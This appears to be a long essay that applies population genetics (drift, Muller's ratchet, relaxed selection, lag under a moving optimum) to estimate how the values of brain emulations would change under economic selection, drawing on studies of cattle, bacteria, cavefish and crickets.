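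### Drift among billions of copies

Once clans are large, chance acting on individual copies changes very little. If a share $p$ of workers holds a neutral value, drift typically changes that share in one round by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N_e}}$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population in which chance would act equally strongly. With a billion independent copies, half of whom hold the value, the typical change is 0.0016 percentage points.

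Selection can overcome drift unless the advantage or disadvantage is tiny. According to the nearly neutral rule, which *Longevity and the drift barrier* uses to explain ageing, a harmful variant can spread through a whole population by chance if

$$|s| < \frac{1}{N_e}$$

With a billion copies, the disadvantage would have to be below one in a billion per round, but with an $N_e$ of 20 it could be as large as 0.05. In the low case, that is the whole effect of a 10% gap in productivity.

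This rule applies to the long run, but the em era is short. Over 24 rounds, selection changes the log odds of a value by $24s$, while drift typically changes them by about $2\sqrt{24/N_e}$ if half the workers hold the value. These changes are equal when $s$ is 0.09 if $N_e$ is 20, and when $s$ is about 0.00001 if $N_e$ is a billion. Chance therefore matters more than the rule suggests, but it still has almost no influence if the copies succeed or fail independently.

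Copies of the same template, which form a clan, often would not succeed or fail independently. When one copy loses a client, another may gain one, and the luck cancels out. But when a scandal ruins the clan's reputation, all its copies lose work together. For such shared luck, the effective population size is closer to the effective number of clans than to the number of copies.

In dairy cattle, the effective population size can be far smaller than the headcount, because artificial insemination lets one bull father thousands of calves. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports an effective population size of 96 for French Holsteins, or 0.003% of the headcount, which implies about three million animals. *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle* compares estimates ranging from 39 in the United States to 114 in Canada.

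Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, was one of the most heavily used Holstein bulls. He had more than 16,000 daughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, according to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*. He also carried a faulty gene that ended pregnancies when a calf inherited it from both parents, causing an estimated 500,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over three decades. The fault went unnoticed at first because a single copy does no obvious harm.

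Clonal crops can share a weakness even more completely. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most exported bananas were Gros Michel, a single variety that growers propagated from offshoots. A soil fungus that could kill one plant could kill nearly all of them, and growers eventually had to switch to Cavendish, another clone. A widely copied em might similarly have a grievance, or a weakness for some argument, that no trial revealed. Unlike banana growers, trainers could try to correct the flaw in a new template, but by then the clan might already do a tenth of the world's work.

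### Luck in wealth and early position

*Variations* predicts that the top few clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. Hanson attributes this to new edits, learning which clans are best at which jobs, and random drift in each clan's capital, which could increase the top clans' share even if all clans were equally skilled.

Suppose 1,000 clans start equally rich, and luck makes each clan's wealth grow by about 20% more or less than average in each doubling (an invented figure). After 24 doublings, the luckiest clan would have about 15 times the average wealth, and the effective number of owners would have fallen to roughly 400. If the luck were twice as large, the effective number would fall to about 50. With 20% luck, a clan one standard deviation luckier than average would gain as much over the 24 doublings as it would from an advantage of 0.04 per doubling, which is close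 to the low-case effect of a 10% lead in productivity.

Hanson expects something similar for individual fortunes. In *Future Wealth Inequity* he points out that people today die after roughly similar lifespans, tend to spend more as they get richer, and often have heirs with different spending habits. Some ems could live indefinitely and keep reinvesting most of their wealth, as successful firms do. He estimates that this could raise the richest individual's share of the world's wealth from 0.04% to about 4%, although a larger population would lower that figure. Some of this inequality would come from differences in thrift and skill rather than luck.

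Wealth can help a clan win jobs because it can pay for more training, more test copies and the hardware to run them. Early fame would also help if customers prefer familiar clans. On Pingelap, one carrier's gene became ten times more common after the typhoon. A clan that happened to win the first large contracts could likewise spread its founder's values through much of the workforce, even if several other clans would have done the job just as well.

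### Copies that live different lives

Copies of one template start with the same values but then have different colleagues, assignments and disappointments. Hanson expects newly copied teams to quickly develop their own cultures. Clans might counteract this by using statistics from similar copies to coach their members, though he thinks distinctive team cultures would make such advice less useful.

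If the changes are independent, they mostly cancel out over a large clan, so its members become more varied but their average stays about the same. The average moves when a trainer saves one copy and uses it as the template for all the rest. In the earlier example, a few years of training made copies differ by 0.3 standard deviations in some value. Ten successive templates, each saved from a single trainee, would typically move a clan's average by $0.3\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95, standard deviations, even if the value had nothing to do with productivity. The average over 20 equal clans would typically shift by 0.21, almost as much as the error from the founding sample, and the two together come to about 0.31. This assumes that clans change independently. If they all took the same training course, any change it produced in every clan would remain in the average.

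Restarting every copy from one saved state, as Shulman proposed, would prevent such changes, but the copies would lose whatever they learned since that state was saved. If experience would make a worker 2% more productive each year, an employer who always returns to the same state would get about 18% less output after ten years than one who let the worker keep learning.

Shulman also suggested saving a new state once a copy has learned something useful. The saved state keeps the skill along with whatever else changed in that copy. A trainer with a hundred trainees could look for one who learned the job and hardly changed in a given value, but would probably do so only for values that matter to the job, such as loyalty.

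### Why archives stop Muller's ratchet

Organisms that reproduce only by copying themselves can also decay through chance, a process called Muller's ratchet after the geneticist Hermann Muller. In the standard model, each offspring gets an average of $U$ new harmful mutations, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction $s$. In a population of $N$, the number of individuals with no harmful mutations settles at about

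$$N e^{-U/s}$$

With a million individuals, a $U$ of 0.1 and an $s$ of 0.01, only 45 individuals have no mutations. Sooner or later, this group dies out by chance. Mutations rarely reverse, and without recombination two damaged lineages cannot combine their sound parts. The fittest remaining individuals then have one mutation, and they can die out by chance too.

Ems can recover, because an operator can restart a copy archived before the damage. Microbiologists similarly freeze samples during an experiment and later revive the ancestors to compare them with their descendants. With copies archived every few subjective minutes, a clan never has to lose an earlier version of itself permanently.

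Somebody still has to notice the change, want to reverse it, and pay to restore an archived em. The restored em would lack every skill its clan had learned since the save, and because jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, it might need decades of subjective retraining. A firm would pay for that to recover a reliable bookkeeper, but probably not a love of music. Archives also contain only people who were scanned, so if a value was missing from the founding sample, ems could recover it only by learning it or by scanning a living human who still held it.

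## Estimate how fast unused traits decay

Ems reproduce by copying, so sexual desire and the wish for children no longer help a lineage to grow. Biologists call this relaxed selection, meaning that the pressure that maintained a trait has weakened or ended. The eyes of many cave animals have withered under relaxed selection, but Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) caution in *Relaxed selection in the wild* against assuming that other unused traits will soon do the same. Biologists can often predict how a trait will change under a strong new pressure, but when an old pressure disappears, the outcome depends on everything else that still affects the trait.

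A trait that loses one use may still have others. Plants that people carry to a new region often leave their old insect enemies behind, but general defences such as tannins also work against the insects they meet there. Sexual desire would similarly stay useful to ems if Hanson is right that love and sex help people form working relationships.

### Three routes to loss

A trait that is no longer useful can disappear in three ways. Mutations that damage it can build up, because selection no longer removes them. The trait may also use up resources, so individuals without it do better. For example, some plants that stopped making defensive chemicals put more into growth or seeds. Finally, losing the trait may improve another trait that depends on the same genes. For example, when fruit flies in a laboratory evolve to lay eggs earlier, they become worse at surviving hunger and drought.

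The speed of the first route depends on the mutation rate, and the speed of the other two depends on how much an individual gains by losing the trait. That gain varies with the environment. Hall and Colegrave found that bacteria with no use for swimming lost the ability at different rates in different environments (*Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*).

### Bacteria that lived on glucose

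The best measurements come from 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski started in 1988. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population to a fresh flask, where it goes through six or seven generations. Glucose is the only food in the flasks that the original strain could use, so traits needed only for living on other foods went out of use on the first day.

In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported on the first 20,000 generations. Using a commercial test of how strongly cells respire on 95 different foods, they found that respiration had fallen on many of them. Separate populations had lost the same functions, mostly early on, when they were adapting fastest to glucose. Random damage would not produce such a regular pattern, so they concluded that mutations that helped on glucose had harmed other functions, which is the third route. Mutations with no effect on survival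 also seemed to spread too slowly to explain the early losses. Cooper (2014) explains in *The Origins of Specialization* that such mutations spread through a population as often as they arise in one genome, about once in a thousand generations.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, overturned this conclusion. When they repeated the respiration test, it also showed a decline on glucose, even though the bacteria had become far better at growing on glucose. They then measured growth directly, mostly on foods where the earlier test had shown losses. Some populations had developed faults in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold, so the table lists them separately. Each count in the table is one strain on one food.

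| | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew slower |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 generations, normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 generations, high mutation rate | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 generations, normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 generations, high mutation rate | 39 | 115 |

After more than 20 years without these foods, populations with a normal mutation rate had more often become better at using them than worse. Most of the decay was in the fast-mutating populations, which points to the first route. Exceptions included the ability to use the sugar ribose, which every population lost early.

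Some of the functions that seemed lost were only impaired. Fast-mutating strains that could not grow on a food at their usual 37°C could often do so at 30°C (35 of 61 cases), probably because mutations had made their proteins less stable in the heat. Which functions will last is also hard to predict. Maddamsetti (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes*, followed the experiment to 62,750 generations and found that the enzymes selection protected differed from one population to another.

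If a trait has a constant chance $u$ of being lost in each generation, the time until half of all lineages have lost it is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{u}$$

Suppose a function depends on a thousandth of the bacterium's genome, and any mutation in that part destroys the function. If the genome mutates once per thousand generations, $u$ is one in a million and the half-life is 693,000 generations. At a hundred times that mutation rate, the half-life is 6,930 generations. After 50,000 generations, lineages with the lower rate would keep 95% of such functions, and lineages with the higher rate would keep less than 1%. The real contrast is milder, partly because many mutations do no harm and the fast-mutating populations began mutating fast only later.

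### Why cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican fish *Astyanax mexicanus* lives in rivers and in caves, and the cave form is blind. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) estimates that vision uses 15% of the resting metabolism of a one-gram fish with eyes and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish. Cavefish may save more energy through a change in their metabolism than through losing their sight. *Eyeless Mexican cavefish save energy by eliminating the circadian rhythm in metabolism* (2014), by the same researchers, reports that cavefish use 27% less energy because their metabolism no longer speeds up by day.

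*Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) reports that cavefish embryos still start to build eyes, which then degenerate. Any energy the fish save therefore probably comes from not having to maintain eyes. The third route may also contribute, since a signal that gives cavefish more taste buds also kills the cells of the lens.

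Other evidence suggests that selection was not the only cause. In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss*, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) found that smaller eyes did not help young fish catch prey in the dark. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes another cavefish that has lost its eyes but still generates electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. A fish that can sustain this is probably not short of food. Culver and colleagues conclude that selection and neutral mutation most likely both matter.

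The cavefish lost their eyes and sight fairly quickly, but most of their genes for vision seem to be intact. They have lived in darkness for 20,000 years or more, according to *Expression of extraocular opsin genes and light-dependent basal activity of blind cavefish*. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* searched 47 cavefish genomes for broken copies of known vision genes and found them in only four genes.

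### Behaviour that outlasts its use

The closest parallel to an em's unused desires is behaviour that animals no longer need. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) collects many examples. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, and several cricket populations have evolved silent wings. The males still move their wings as if singing, which uses energy but attracts no females.

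| Behaviour | Time without its old use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singing movements of silent crickets | At least 50 generations | No less effort |
| Schooling in guppies moved away from predators | About 50 generations | No change, though another population schooled less after about 100 |
| Rejection of foreign eggs by weaver birds on Hispaniola | 100–200 years | Still present, but their own eggs have become less distinctive |
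| Defences of California ground squirrels against snakes | 70,000–300,000 years | Still present to some degree, but resistance to venom has fallen |
| Recognition of snakes by Arctic ground squirrels | About 3 million years | Gone |

Rayner and colleagues suggest two main reasons why unused behaviours persist. A reaction triggered only by the sight of a snake does almost no harm to an animal living where there are no snakes. Behaviours also share nerve circuits, so a mutation that removed a useless one might damage a useful one. For example, the circuit that moves a cricket's wings is closely tied to the circuits for its other behaviours.

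Some behaviours disappear quickly, and Rayner and colleagues note that nobody has tested statistically whether behaviour generally outlasts body parts. Biologists may also be more likely to report a useless behaviour that persists than one that has vanished. Even so, an em era only long enough for 10 to 20 full careers is short compared with most of these times, so ems would lose hardly any unused desires if those decayed at the pace of animal behaviour.

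### Why copying errors hardly matter

Ems should lose even less through the first route. Hanson expects them to run on digital, fault-tolerant hardware and to reproduce by exact copying. Nobody has measured an error rate for ems, so the loss rates here are assumptions.

Suppose copying errors remove a given value from one copy in a billion. If each copy is made from the one before, the value has a half-life of 693 million copies. A lineage that ran at 1,000 times human speed and made a new copy every subjective day would go through 730,000 copies in two calendar years, with a 0.07% chance of losing the value. If the error rate were one in a million, the chance would be about 52%.

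Real lineages would rarely be that long, because employers would start most working copies from the same saved state, and a single em can become a million in 20 rounds of doubling. Operators can also catch copying errors by comparing each copy's digital fingerprint with the original's. A random error has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of getting past a 256-bit fingerprint. This check can't detect what an em forgets during its life, but a fresh copy of the saved state would still remember it.

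### What a deletion would save

The second route could still operate, because engineers might delete an unused function to save computing. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Scott Alexander saw no reason for a company to turn down an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power.

Removing a function that takes 1% of an em's computing saves at most 1% of its hardware cost. If hardware and power make up only a quarter of what a worker costs, which is about the lowest share that Hanson's wage estimate allows, the saving is 0.25% of the total. Suppose instead that they make up nearly all of it. Let $c$ be the share of computing saved, $p$ the share of output lost because the cut damages something else, $N$ the number of workers who run the trimmed version, and $T$ the number of subjective years they run it. To a good approximation, the deletion pays if

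$$(c - p)\,N\,T > R$$

where $R$ is the cost of finding and testing the cut, in years of one worker's cost.

Engineers first need to show that $p$ is smaller than 1%. If luck makes an em's output vary by 30%, comparing 28,800 copies of each version gives a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point. Running all 57,600 copies for a year uses 57,600 worker-years of labor, even if they produce nothing useful. A clan with a million workers saves 10,000 worker-years each subjective year, so it makes up for the test in about six subjective years, or a little over two days of clock time. A more thorough search that tests a million copies for a decade each uses ten million worker-years. The same clan would need 1,000 subjective years to make up for that, which is at least half the era, while a clan with a billion workers would need one year.

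Large clans would therefore make such a cut if they could find a safe one. But desires are poor candidates because they probably use very little computing. The hypothalamus, which helps to regulate sexual drive, makes up roughly 0.3% of the human brain, and it also regulates hunger, sleep and the response to stress. If computing is proportional to volume, removing only the part that serves sexual desire might save 0.1%. A 0.1% fall in output would cancel that saving, and ruling out so small a fall would take a hundred times as many test copies, or 2.88 million of each version.

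Turning off a drive that is seldom active may save even less computation. If the emulator skips inactive cells, the drive already uses almost none. If it calculates every cell at every step, turning the drive off saves nothing unless engineers also remove its cells.

An employer who wanted to save computing would do better to look for large systems that the job hardly uses. The cerebellum, for example, holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons and mainly coordinates movement, and a simpler program might move a virtual body instead. Employers have a stronger reason to remove a desire that distracts the em from work, but that is ordinary selection against a trait that lowers productivity, and it would happen at the rates estimated earlier.

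### Damage that nobody checks for

Edits could also bring back something like the first route, since an engineer who improves concentration may weaken the wish for children without anyone noticing. Untested side effects act on unused traits much as mutations do in bacteria, so a heavily edited clan resembles a fast-mutating population.

The same formula applies, with edits in place of generations. If each edit has a 1% chance of destroying a given unused desire (an invented figure), the half-life is 69 edits. A clan that adopts three edits per doubling would reach that in 23 doublings, almost all of a two-year era. At 5% per edit, the half-life is 14 edits, or less than five doublings. Edits may therefore remove more unused desires than copying errors and deliberate deletion combined, unless trainers go back to an earlier saved state.

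A desire is more likely to last if it shares circuits with something useful. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy, in which a trait that still has a use helps preserve one that doesn't because the same genes affect both. An edit that removed an em's desire for company might also make it worse at dealing with clients, in which case its employer would reject the edit. Biologists had not directly demonstrated this effect in a wild population when Lahti and colleagues wrote, although the crickets' circuits make it plausible.

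### Testing Hanson's prediction

Hanson predicts that ems will lose inclinations, such as the inclination to parent, before they lose major capacities, and that the most entrenched features will last longest. He also thinks demand for sex and lasting romantic relationships will probably persist, even if employers suppress sexual desire in some ems.

Some of the biology supports this order. Females of one species of katydid, a relative of the crickets, reproduce without males. They still hear well but barely approach the song of males from a closely related species. They seem to have lost the inclination to approach but kept the ability to hear, perhaps because hearing has other uses. Similarly, *Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* found that plants whose flowers had lost their colour had kept the core genes for making the pigment.

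The silent crickets show the opposite order, since they lost the ability to sing but kept the urge. A rattlesnake on the island of Santa Catalina likewise has almost no rattle but still shakes its tail when threatened. An em is in much the same position as the cricket, because a scan copies the wish to have a child but not the body that could bear or father one.

These differences seem to depend more on how much of a burden a trait is than on whether it is an inclination or a capacity. In insects that have stopped reproducing sexually, females tend to lose their sexual traits more than the rare males do. Those traits can harm the females, whereas the males leave no descendants whatever they do. For ems, edits to save computing are more likely to remove large capacities than inclinations, while edits to remove distractions put inclinations at risk. Hanson's order is most likely if employers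 mainly edit minds to keep them on task.

The evidence for entrenchment is better, but it applies only partly to engineers. Evolution can remove a useless behaviour only when a mutation happens to do so without causing other damage. Engineers can look for such a change and test it on thousands of copies, so they might remove within a month a feature that lasted a million years in animals. The shared circuits would still make a safe change hard to find, and the search would be worth paying for only if keeping the desire was expensive.

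If an em can live with an unfulfilled wish for children, the wish probably costs its employer little, so it would survive unless another edit happened to damage it. But employers would have a reason to select against the wish if it made the em unhappy enough to work badly, or led it to ask for time and hardware to raise a child.

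## Allow for conditions that keep changing

The selection advantages estimated so far are constant from one doubling to the next. If the qualities that employers pay for keep changing, a value may gain share for a while and then lose it, and the workforce may never reach selection equilibrium, the state in which no available variant would gain further share. Humans have lived out of equilibrium for thousands of years, and their history gives some idea of what happens to values under those conditions.

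### Why humans are out of equilibrium

Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and a woman would donate eggs. Hardly anyone does, because few people have a strong desire for descendants as such. They want sex, and many want to bring up children, but couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expects that human preferences would adapt if technology and society stopped changing. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might adapt sooner, as it has among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women have had nine children on average.

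Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime". In his account, farming changed people's surroundings faster than genetic selection could adapt people to them, and industry then changed those surroundings faster than even cultural selection could keep up. People still show off through art, conversation and politics, as foragers did, whether or not it still brings them useful allies. They also have weak defences against mass-produced food, drugs, music and propaganda. He considers low fertility in rich countries the most dramatic sign of how badly adapted people have become to their surroundings.

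Hanson also thinks that many forager values survived farming, even though religion and pressure to conform made people act like farmers. As industry made people richer, they worried less about the threats behind those pressures, and their values moved back towards leisure, tolerance and self-direction. If he is right, forager values lasted through about 10,000 years of farming, or some 400 generations. Modern values match them only loosely, since people today accept crowded cities and a degree of control by their bosses that foragers would not have tolerated.

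He expects low wages to reverse this recent trend and make ems more conservative. This could happen without any selection, because the same person can hold different values when poor than when rich.

### A model of a moving target

Biologists have a standard model of a population whose best possible trait keeps changing. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande developed it in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, set out the equations. At any moment, one level of the trait is best (the optimum), and fitness falls with distance from it along a bell curve. The optimum moves by $k$ standard deviations per generation, and in each generation selection closes a fraction of the gap between the population's average and the optimum:

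$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{G}{V}$$

Here $G$ is the fraction of the trait's total variance that is heritable. $V$ is the width of selection, which is large if individuals far from the optimum can still do well.

At first the average falls behind. As the gap widens, selection moves the average further in each generation, until it moves as fast as the optimum does. From then on the lag is constant:

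$$L = \frac{kV}{G}$$

If $k$ is 0.05, $V$ is 20 and $G$ is 0.5, the lag is 0.05 × 20 / 0.5, or 2 standard deviations. A lag multiplies average fitness by about $e^{-L^2/2V}$, so a lag of 2 reduces fitness by about 10%. With a tenth of the heritable variance ($G$ = 0.05), the lag would be 20 standard deviations and fitness would fall to about one part in 22,000. No ordinary animal population could survive that. If each individual had two offspring, the population could keep up with a $k$ of about 0.13 when $G$ is 0.5, but only 0.013 when $G$ is 0.05.

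Weak selection makes the lag larger, because the population has to fall far behind before selection is strong enough to move it at the required speed. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) call this a "slippery slope" in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. A value that only slightly affects an em's work could therefore stay close to its human average for the whole era, even if some other level would be much more productive.

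The model can also estimate a lag when the optimum is unknown. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* does this by multiplying $V$ by the strength of selection on the trait, which is the proportional gain in fitness from one extra standard deviation. Conscientiousness correlates at 0.21 with job performance today. If one standard deviation of performance is worth 40% of output, as in an earlier example, one standard deviation of conscientiousness goes with 8.4% more output. If fitness is proportional to output and $V$ is 20, the average person is 1.7 standard deviations less conscientious than is best for today's jobs. Choosing the 1,000 most productive people would close 1.1 standard deviations of that gap. But this value of $V$ is a guess, and doubling it would double the estimated gap.

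### How quickly minds could follow

Bürger and Lynch thought a typical wild population could keep up with a change of about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, or perhaps only 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated nearly 120,000 populations with characteristics based on measurements from nature. Only 5.1% of the populations kept up for 240,000 generations, and those gained about twice as much new variation from mutation as the others. Pagel and colleagues concluded that most species can sustain no more than 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation.

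Breeders achieve much faster changes. In experiments that Pagel and colleagues cite, fruit flies gained about 0.2 standard deviations of a trait per generation for 75 to 90 generations. Experimenters in such studies typically discard 80–95% of the animals each generation and breed the rest back to full numbers. Employers can similarly discard nearly every candidate and fill the workforce with copies of the best one. The rates of change that wild animals can survive therefore don't limit ems, but a shortage of variation still does.

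The first 1,000 people copied would vary almost as much as other humans in most traits besides productivity, so employers would have plenty to choose from if jobs began to reward something new. But if the ideal level of a trait starts at the average and moves by 0.05 standard deviations per round, it passes the most extreme of those 1,000 people after about 65 rounds. If only 20 people had been copied, it would pass the most extreme of them after about 37. The gap then grows by 0.05 standard deviations per round until trainers, engineers or new scans provide a better mind.

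Large sexual populations have an advantage when conditions keep changing. As the optimum moves, rare variants become common and combine, which increases heritable variance. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* reports a large increase even when the optimum wanders at random. Bürger and Krall found that asexual populations usually get no such increase, and Bürger (1999) concluded that sex may be much more useful under steady change than biologists had thought. Ems that only copy themselves would have to rely on edits and training instead.

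Archived copies would preserve clans that had lost their jobs, which would help if old conditions returned. Some species similarly have seeds or eggs that lie dormant for years, and Kopp and Matuszewski note that this preserves variants that selection would otherwise remove.

### Does an em economy change quickly?

An economy that doubles every month grows fast by the calendar, but a typical em would experience each doubling as about 83 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said he also expects growth to come more from rising numbers of ems than from innovation. The era would last 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years, so the innovation he expects would reach a typical em at roughly a tenth to a fifth of today's pace. He thinks a typical em's world would feel more stable than ours.

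The lag depends on how much conditions change in each round of selection. In the table, the optimum moves by 0.1 standard deviations per doubling, or 2.4 over two years, and each round closes a fortieth of the gap. Both rates are invented, and in practice the fraction of the gap closed per round would differ between kinds of selection.

| Round of selection | Movement of the optimum per round | Lag after two years (standard deviations) |
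|---|---|---|
| Doubling of the economy (ownership) | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Century-long career | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Eleven-year course and trial | 0.013 | 0.5 |
| Subjective day | 0.000003 | under 0.001 |

The average owner would have covered only a quarter of the distance to equilibrium, while templates from repeated eleven-year courses would have covered about four fifths. Daily hiring would leave almost no lag, but only if employers had a suitable template to switch to. Working ems could therefore be close to equilibrium while the owners of most wealth were still far from it.

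Training would also reduce how much adaptation selection has to produce. Kopp and Matuszewski describe models in which individuals adjust to new conditions during their lives, which makes the optimum seem to move more slowly. If retraining covered 80% of every change, selection would have to cover only the remaining 20%, and the lag of 2 in the first example would fall to 0.4. Values would also change less, provided the training taught new skills without altering what the trainees wanted.

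Conditions that reverse every few rounds also have little lasting effect. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) says that populations can follow fluctuations more easily if one period resembles the next. If demand were high for cautious accountants one year and for bold ones the next, the average em would end up about as cautious as it began.

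There are three reasons to expect faster change than Hanson's stable picture suggests. The first is the transition into the em era, when people scanned from a human economy would suddenly have to work under new laws, at new speeds and alongside copies of themselves. In the model, a sudden change in conditions leaves a gap that halves every 27 rounds if each round closes a fortieth of it. Eleven-year courses would halve the gap in 3.6 months, while selection through ownership would take 27 months, which is longer than the whole era.

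Edits could also change which qualities give ems an advantage, especially during the early burst of discovery that Hanson expects. If one edit made every em attentive, clans whose founders were naturally attentive would lose their advantage, and employers would start choosing ems for some other quality. The same edits would supply some of the variation ems need to adapt to the change.

Competing AI could change conditions even more. If AI took over em jobs one at a time, the work left for ems would keep changing. AI could also make a lag more dangerous. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that evolution depends on how well individuals do relative to one another, while a population's survival depends on how well it does in absolute terms. If all clans lag equally, employers still have to hire one of them until AI can do the job, but then they can replace them all.

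### Why a lag can still change values

A lag leaves some old values in place, but selection for a moving trait can also pull other traits away from where they would otherwise settle. Kopp and Matuszewski describe this as the "flying-kite effect". Suppose two traits have the same heritable variance and width of selection, and their heritable parts correlate at $\rho$. Only the first trait's optimum moves. Its lag becomes roughly

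$$L = \frac{kV}{G(1-\rho^2)}$$

and the second trait settles at a distance of $\rho L$ from its own optimum, even though that optimum never moves.

For example, suppose em jobs demand ever more tolerance of working alone, and this tolerance correlates at 0.5 with weak attachment to friends. With the earlier values of 0.05, 20 and 0.5, tolerance lags about 2.7 standard deviations behind what the jobs demand. Attachment to friends weakens until it is about 1.3 standard deviations below the best level for the ems' work, where selection for good working relationships stops the decline. If attachment made no difference to the work, it would keep weakening by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation that tolerance rose. An observer who looked only at the large lag in tolerance might wrongly conclude that human values were safe.

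A lag can also grow without limit. In the standard model, selection gets stronger as the population falls further behind, but Chevin and Bridle note that this may not happen with other fitness curves. A clan slightly below the required standard can win work by improving a little, but a clan far below it may gain nothing from a small improvement, so the market stops pushing it towards the optimum. That clan would keep its values but have to live on its savings.

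Poorly adapted people can also make lasting choices. In his original post on the dreamtime, quoted in First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, Hanson wrote that our delusions may lead us to do something wonderful or horrible that permanently changes our descendants' options. People today could decide whom to scan first or what rights copies have, and ems might still live with the results after selection had removed the values behind those decisions.

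### Would halting evolution preserve values?

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that with enough further evolution our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants. Humans instead have a jumble of desires that used to lead to descendants. In varied and changing conditions, such desires may keep prompting actions that no longer work, whereas a creature that knows its goal can work out which actions now achieve it. Continual change would therefore favour one particular value, the direct wish for more descendants.

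Among ems, this would matter more for ownership than for hiring, since an employer gains nothing from an accountant's wish for descendants. It would also take a long time. If owners with this wish adapted to change better than others, and so had an advantage of 0.1 per doubling, their share of all wealth would grow from 0.1% to only 1% after 24 doublings. Hanson's prediction is therefore mainly about the time long after the em era.

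He sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would take a government with power over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He also thinks a society that clung to old values in a changing universe would risk slow decay, and he does not consider the result worth it. Partial limits could make things worse, because a rule against copying favours whoever is best at evading it. Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent all unwanted variants without banning experiments, enhancement and social change, and he considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. He would rather change which types prosper, for instance through taxes and subsidies, but he thinks this too would need a single power at the top, because a country that did it alone would fall behind others.

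Over a short era, keeping values fixed could reduce output fairly little. If employers froze every template while the optimum moved by 0.1 standard deviations per doubling, the templates would be 2.4 standard deviations behind after 24 doublings. With a $V$ of 20, and with output falling in the same way as fitness, the frozen ems would then produce 13% less than ems that had kept up. But even that gap would give unfrozen rivals an advantage of 0.29 per doubling in the middle case, so the freeze would last only if its enforcers could keep those rivals out.

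Hanson later added a note that many equilibria may be possible, and that in some of them the behaviour that produces the most descendants might also serve other values. For example, if clients hired only ems who were loyal to their friends, loyalty would help a clan to grow. He warned that the conditions for such an equilibrium may be hard to maintain, and that the equilibrium might drift towards supporting different values. If clients later found an easier way to tell whom they could trust, loyalty to friends would lose its advantage.

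## Estimate how much slack remains and what it protects

A value that no longer helps anyone compete can still last if its holders have enough slack to act on it and survive. But they may survive and still fall behind, so an estimate needs figures for both how much they can spend on the value and how fast that spending shrinks their share of the work or the wealth.

### Where slack could come from

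The obvious measure of slack is the gap between emulations' wages and the cost of running them. Hanson estimates that wages will fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities, which allows anything from almost no gap to a large one. A passage from his book, quoted by Econlib, puts wages "near the full cost of the computer hardware", which suggests a small gap.

Part of any gap between wages and hardware costs pays for the hours when the em isn't working. An em that works 12 hours of each subjective day needs hardware for all 24, so each hour's wage has to cover at least two hours of hardware. If the em sleeps for eight hours, the other four are free time and account for a sixth of the hardware bill. If the hourly wage were four times the hourly hardware cost, a day's work would pay for two days of running. The surplus could go on savings, fees, training or a shorter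 working day.

Training would use up little of the surplus in a large clan. If a thousand copies each work for 50 subjective years, 35 years of training for their template adds less than 0.1% to the hardware bill, not counting teachers and failed trainees. But a clan that licenses its copies could take the rest of the surplus as a fee, so the em may not receive it.

Falling wages need not reduce slack. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson argues that wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices. If both halve, an em can still afford the same number of free hours.

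Retired ems need very little income because they can run slowly. *Book Review* gives the example of an em that has $10 in savings and would need $100 a year to run at human speed. At a thousandth of that speed, it needs only ten cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings covers indefinitely. Copies could also pool their savings and draw lots to decide which one retires.

Returns would be far higher in an economy that doubles every month. An em whose savings would buy one subjective year of hardware could live on the returns at about eight times human speed. A different danger of slow retirement is that more wars and bankruptcies happen in each subjective year.

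Biological humans would own nearly everything when the first ems appeared, and Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls. Living costs would explain little of that fall, because humans run much more slowly than typical ems, which each have to pay for 83 years of living in a single month. Suppose a person with $1 million invested at the economy's growth rate spends $5,000 a month. After 24 doublings of the economy, that person would still have over 99% of the wealth of someone who had spent nothing. Most of the fall in humans' share would have to come from lower returns, taxes, theft or the savings of ems.

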